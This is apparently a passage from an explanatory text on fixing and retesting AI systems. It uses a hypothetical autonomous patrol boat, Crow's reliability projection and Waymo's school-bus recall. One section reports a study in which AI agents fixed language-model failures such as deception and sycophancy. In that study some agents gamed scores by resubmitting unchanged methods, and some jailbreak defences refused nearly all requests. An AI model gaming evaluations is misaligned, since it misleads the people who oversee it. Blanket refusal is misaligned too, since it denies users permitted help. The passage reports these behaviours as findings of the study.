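Retraining ranks above a runtime limit, but engineers can usually check a simple limit more thoroughly than a retrained network. The authority could sensibly close the channel to the boat at once and reopen it when the builder has retrained the network and added the limit. Waymo took a similar approach to flooded roads in 2026. On faster roads, its software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy while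 it worked on a final one.

### Accepting the risk

No remedy removes every risk, so someone has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Under the Pentagon's rules, the senior acquisition official of the armed service accepts high risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. A representative of the users must formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The risk must be accepted before people are exposed to the hazard, including during tests.

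A programme can legitimately accept a risk when it has described the risk honestly and shown why better remedies are impractical. The person who signs the acceptance needs the authority to delay the system, since otherwise the signature is a formality. For the patrol boat, the project manager could accept the 49-metre passes, but only the head of the port authority should be able to accept the towline risk. The tug company should also have a say, because its crews would be in danger.

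The acceptance should name the software version and the conditions it assumes. If building a new pier raised the share of transits with tows to 1.5%, the estimate of three deaths in ten years would become eleven, and the old acceptance should no longer count. If no remedy is good enough and nobody with authority will accept the risk, the programme has to hold the system back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

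### Testing the fix

The builder retrains the tracking software until the boat goes round the barge on its 80-metre line. This is another example of the pesticide paradox, because the boat would now pass this test whether it had learned to recognise tows in general or only this tug and barge.

The case is still useful as a regression test. If a later version fails it, the engineers know that something has broken. To find out whether the fix works on the rest of the failure region, they need held-out tests, such as other barges, lines of 70 and 95 metres, and a tug towing two barges. The searchers should choose these tests before they see the fix and not show them to the builder.

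Held-out tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a useless fix has a 10% chance of passing a small held-out set by luck. If the builder can submit ten such fixes, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) lets programmes repeat training and checking until a model reaches its required scores, which makes the rule on withheld test data more important. Searchers should limit the number of attempts and replace any case whose details have reached the builder.

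After the fix, they also need to search again for tows that the boat still doesn't recognise and for ordinary traffic that it now mistakes for tows. For instance, if the boat treats two ferries in line as a tow, it may wait in the ferry lane for them to pass, which would be a new unintended behaviour caused by the fix.

### What retraining changes elsewhere

Programmers who add a rule to ordinary software can often work out which situations it affects. That is much harder with a neural network, because it uses many of the same weights (adjustable numbers) to recognise tows, ferries and kayaks. Let *L* be the network's error on a tow and *f(x)* its output in some other situation *x*. A small training step of size η moves the weights by −η∇*L*, which changes the other output by about

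−η ∇*f(x)* · ∇*L*.

This is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, which ordinary training does not ensure. Engineers often mix old examples with the new ones to limit the damage, but this protects only behaviour that the old examples cover.

After retraining the network, the engineers should repeat the accuracy tests for every type of vessel, all the regression tests, and any test of a monitor that uses the network's output. They can keep results that don't depend on the network, such as radio range.

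Changing the software can change the failure rate, but the engineers may not have to repeat all 299 transits. They can feed the recordings through the old and new software. If both versions give the same commands throughout a transit, its old result still stands. If the commands differ, the engineers have to run the transit again, because the boat would have taken a different path from that moment on and the rest of the recording no longer applies. If the builder used the recordings to train the network or tune the fix, the engineers need a completely new trial.

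### Automated fixes for language models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents carry out much of this process on small language models. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each failure, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, trained a model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They tried to increase the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved,

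(score after − score before) / (1 − score before),

averaged so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve any one benchmark.

The researchers also held out one benchmark for each failure, which tested the same kind of failure with different material, such as games the agents had not used. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untreated model on this benchmark. Because the researchers then used these results to choose among the leading methods, they tested the chosen methods again with Petri, an audit in which one model invents scenarios and talks to another. The chosen methods did better than the untreated models on almost every failure and length of conversation. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

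An experiment with a single benchmark shows why those extra tests were necessary. One team of agents used only one benchmark to tune a model to resist hidden instructions, and achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on it. On two benchmarks the agents had not seen, the model got worse on one (−11.9%) and hardly changed on the other (2.0%). Other teams worked on defending against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Some of their methods scored well by making the model refuse almost everything, and the share of harmless requests it answered fell as low as 6%.

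More tuning didn't always help, even with several benchmarks. On Petri's deception scale, where lower is better, the winning method scored 5.7, a middling one 5.4 and one of the worst 8.1.

The fixes also seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The researchers' check flagged none of these drops because it could reliably detect only those larger than about 11 to 13 points. If the fixes had no effect, the chance of all ten scores falling would be one in 1,024. The evidence is weaker than that because some of the runs shared a model and therefore a starting score, but a real decline still seems likely. A programme that wants to claim a fix did no harm should decide how large a decline it would tolerate and make the test big enough to detect it.

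Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, and one such method reached the top three. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version. This is weaker evidence because Sonnet 5 had used Petri audits to tune the data.

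The study is good evidence that agents can fix failures that have good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark, so somebody still has to find it first.

### Projecting the new failure rate

After several fixes, the port authority may want to estimate the boat's new failure rate before it pays for another trial. The reliability statistician Larry Crow developed a projection for this:

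λ_A + Σ(1 − *d*ᵢ)λᵢ + *d̄h(T)*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *T* is the length of the test, here the number of transits.
- λ_A is the rate of failures that the programme has decided not to fix.
- λᵢ is the rate of each kind of failure that it will fix, which is the number seen divided by *T*.
- *d*ᵢ is the fraction of those failures that the fix will prevent, and *d̄* is the average of these fractions.
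- *h(T)* is the rate at which new kinds of failure were still appearing at the end of the test.

The projection assumes that the transits are representative, that failure rates are constant, and that the builder makes fixes only at the end of the test. In this invented example, an early version of the boat makes 1,000 transits and on two of them passes slightly too close to a slow ferry. The authority accepts these two failures, so λ_A is 0.0020, and the builder will fix the others.

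| Failure involves | Number seen | First seen on transit | *d*ᵢ | Rate left after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tow | 4 | 150 | 0.9 | 0.0004 |
| A yacht turning suddenly | 3 | 240 | 0.7 | 0.0009 |
| Late camera images | 1 | 610 | 0.8 | 0.0002 |
| A kayak | 1 | 820 | 0.6 | 0.0004 |

The last column adds up to 0.0019, and *d̄* is 0.75. Crow estimated *h(T)* from the times when each kind of failure first appeared. With *m* kinds that first appeared on transits *x*ᵢ, the formula is

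*h(T)* = *m*(*m* − 1) / (*T* Σ ln(*T*/*x*ᵢ)) = 12 / (1,000 × 4.02) ≈ 0.0030.

The Good-Turing estimate is 0.0020, because two kinds appeared exactly once. Both are rough with so few kinds. The projected failure rate is

0.0020 + 0.0019 + 0.75 × 0.0030 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%, down from 1.1% in the trial. Someone who assumed that the fixes were perfect and that no other kinds existed would have expected 0.2%.

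The last term contains *d̄* because the failures counted in a test represent both the kinds of failure that appeared and the kinds that didn't. The kinds that appear tend to occur more often than their true rates, which on average makes up for the missing ones. The middle term treats all the counted failures as fixed, so the last term adds back the part that belongs to unseen kinds.

Failures from a targeted search can't go straight into this formula, because their number depends on how often the searchers staged the situation. They would also distort *h(T)*, because the searchers decided when each kind of failure would appear.

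If the authority can tell from harbour records how common the situation is, it can weight the failures by that frequency, as in importance sampling, and report the result as a separate estimate. Adding this estimate to the projection would partly count it twice, because the projection's last term already allows for kinds of failure that the trial missed. Without such records, the authority has no measured rate for the failure and can include it only in the search report.

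### Waymo's school-bus recall

Engineers usually have to guess *d*ᵢ when they make a projection. Measuring it afterwards can also be difficult, as it was with Waymo's December 2025 recall. Some of its cars had stopped for school buses but then driven on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had already programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, it released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. After that, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved, which the older feature had not caused before the release. This is an example of emergent behaviour and of how changing one part of a system can alter behaviour elsewhere.

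Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the behaviour and no collisions. Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, after every car had received the remedy. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its recent fixes sufficient.

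The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five violations between Waymo's 5 November letter about the update and a 20 November memo. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24, although Education Week (2026) gives 23.

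At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. A perfect fix for the August problem would not have prevented this violation, because it belongs to a different failure region. Testers therefore need to check whether the unwanted behaviour has stopped as well as whether the original cause has gone.

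The district had demanded that Waymo narrow its operational domain by not operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Its reluctance is understandable, since the restriction would have removed more than eight hours of service a day. But avoiding only the streets with bus stops during those hours might have removed much less service, and would have protected children while Waymo found out whether the fix worked.

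Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further violation on 25 March 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that 2,895 cars are under review.

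The update may have worked even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete. If there had been, say, 20 violations in 20,000 encounters with stopped buses before the update and 30 in 120,000 afterwards, most violations would have come after the update, but the rate would have fallen from 0.1% to 0.025%, so *d* would be 0.75. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Outsiders need those figures, broken down by date, to calculate how much the update helped.

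Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car receives a citation only if someone records and reports the violation.
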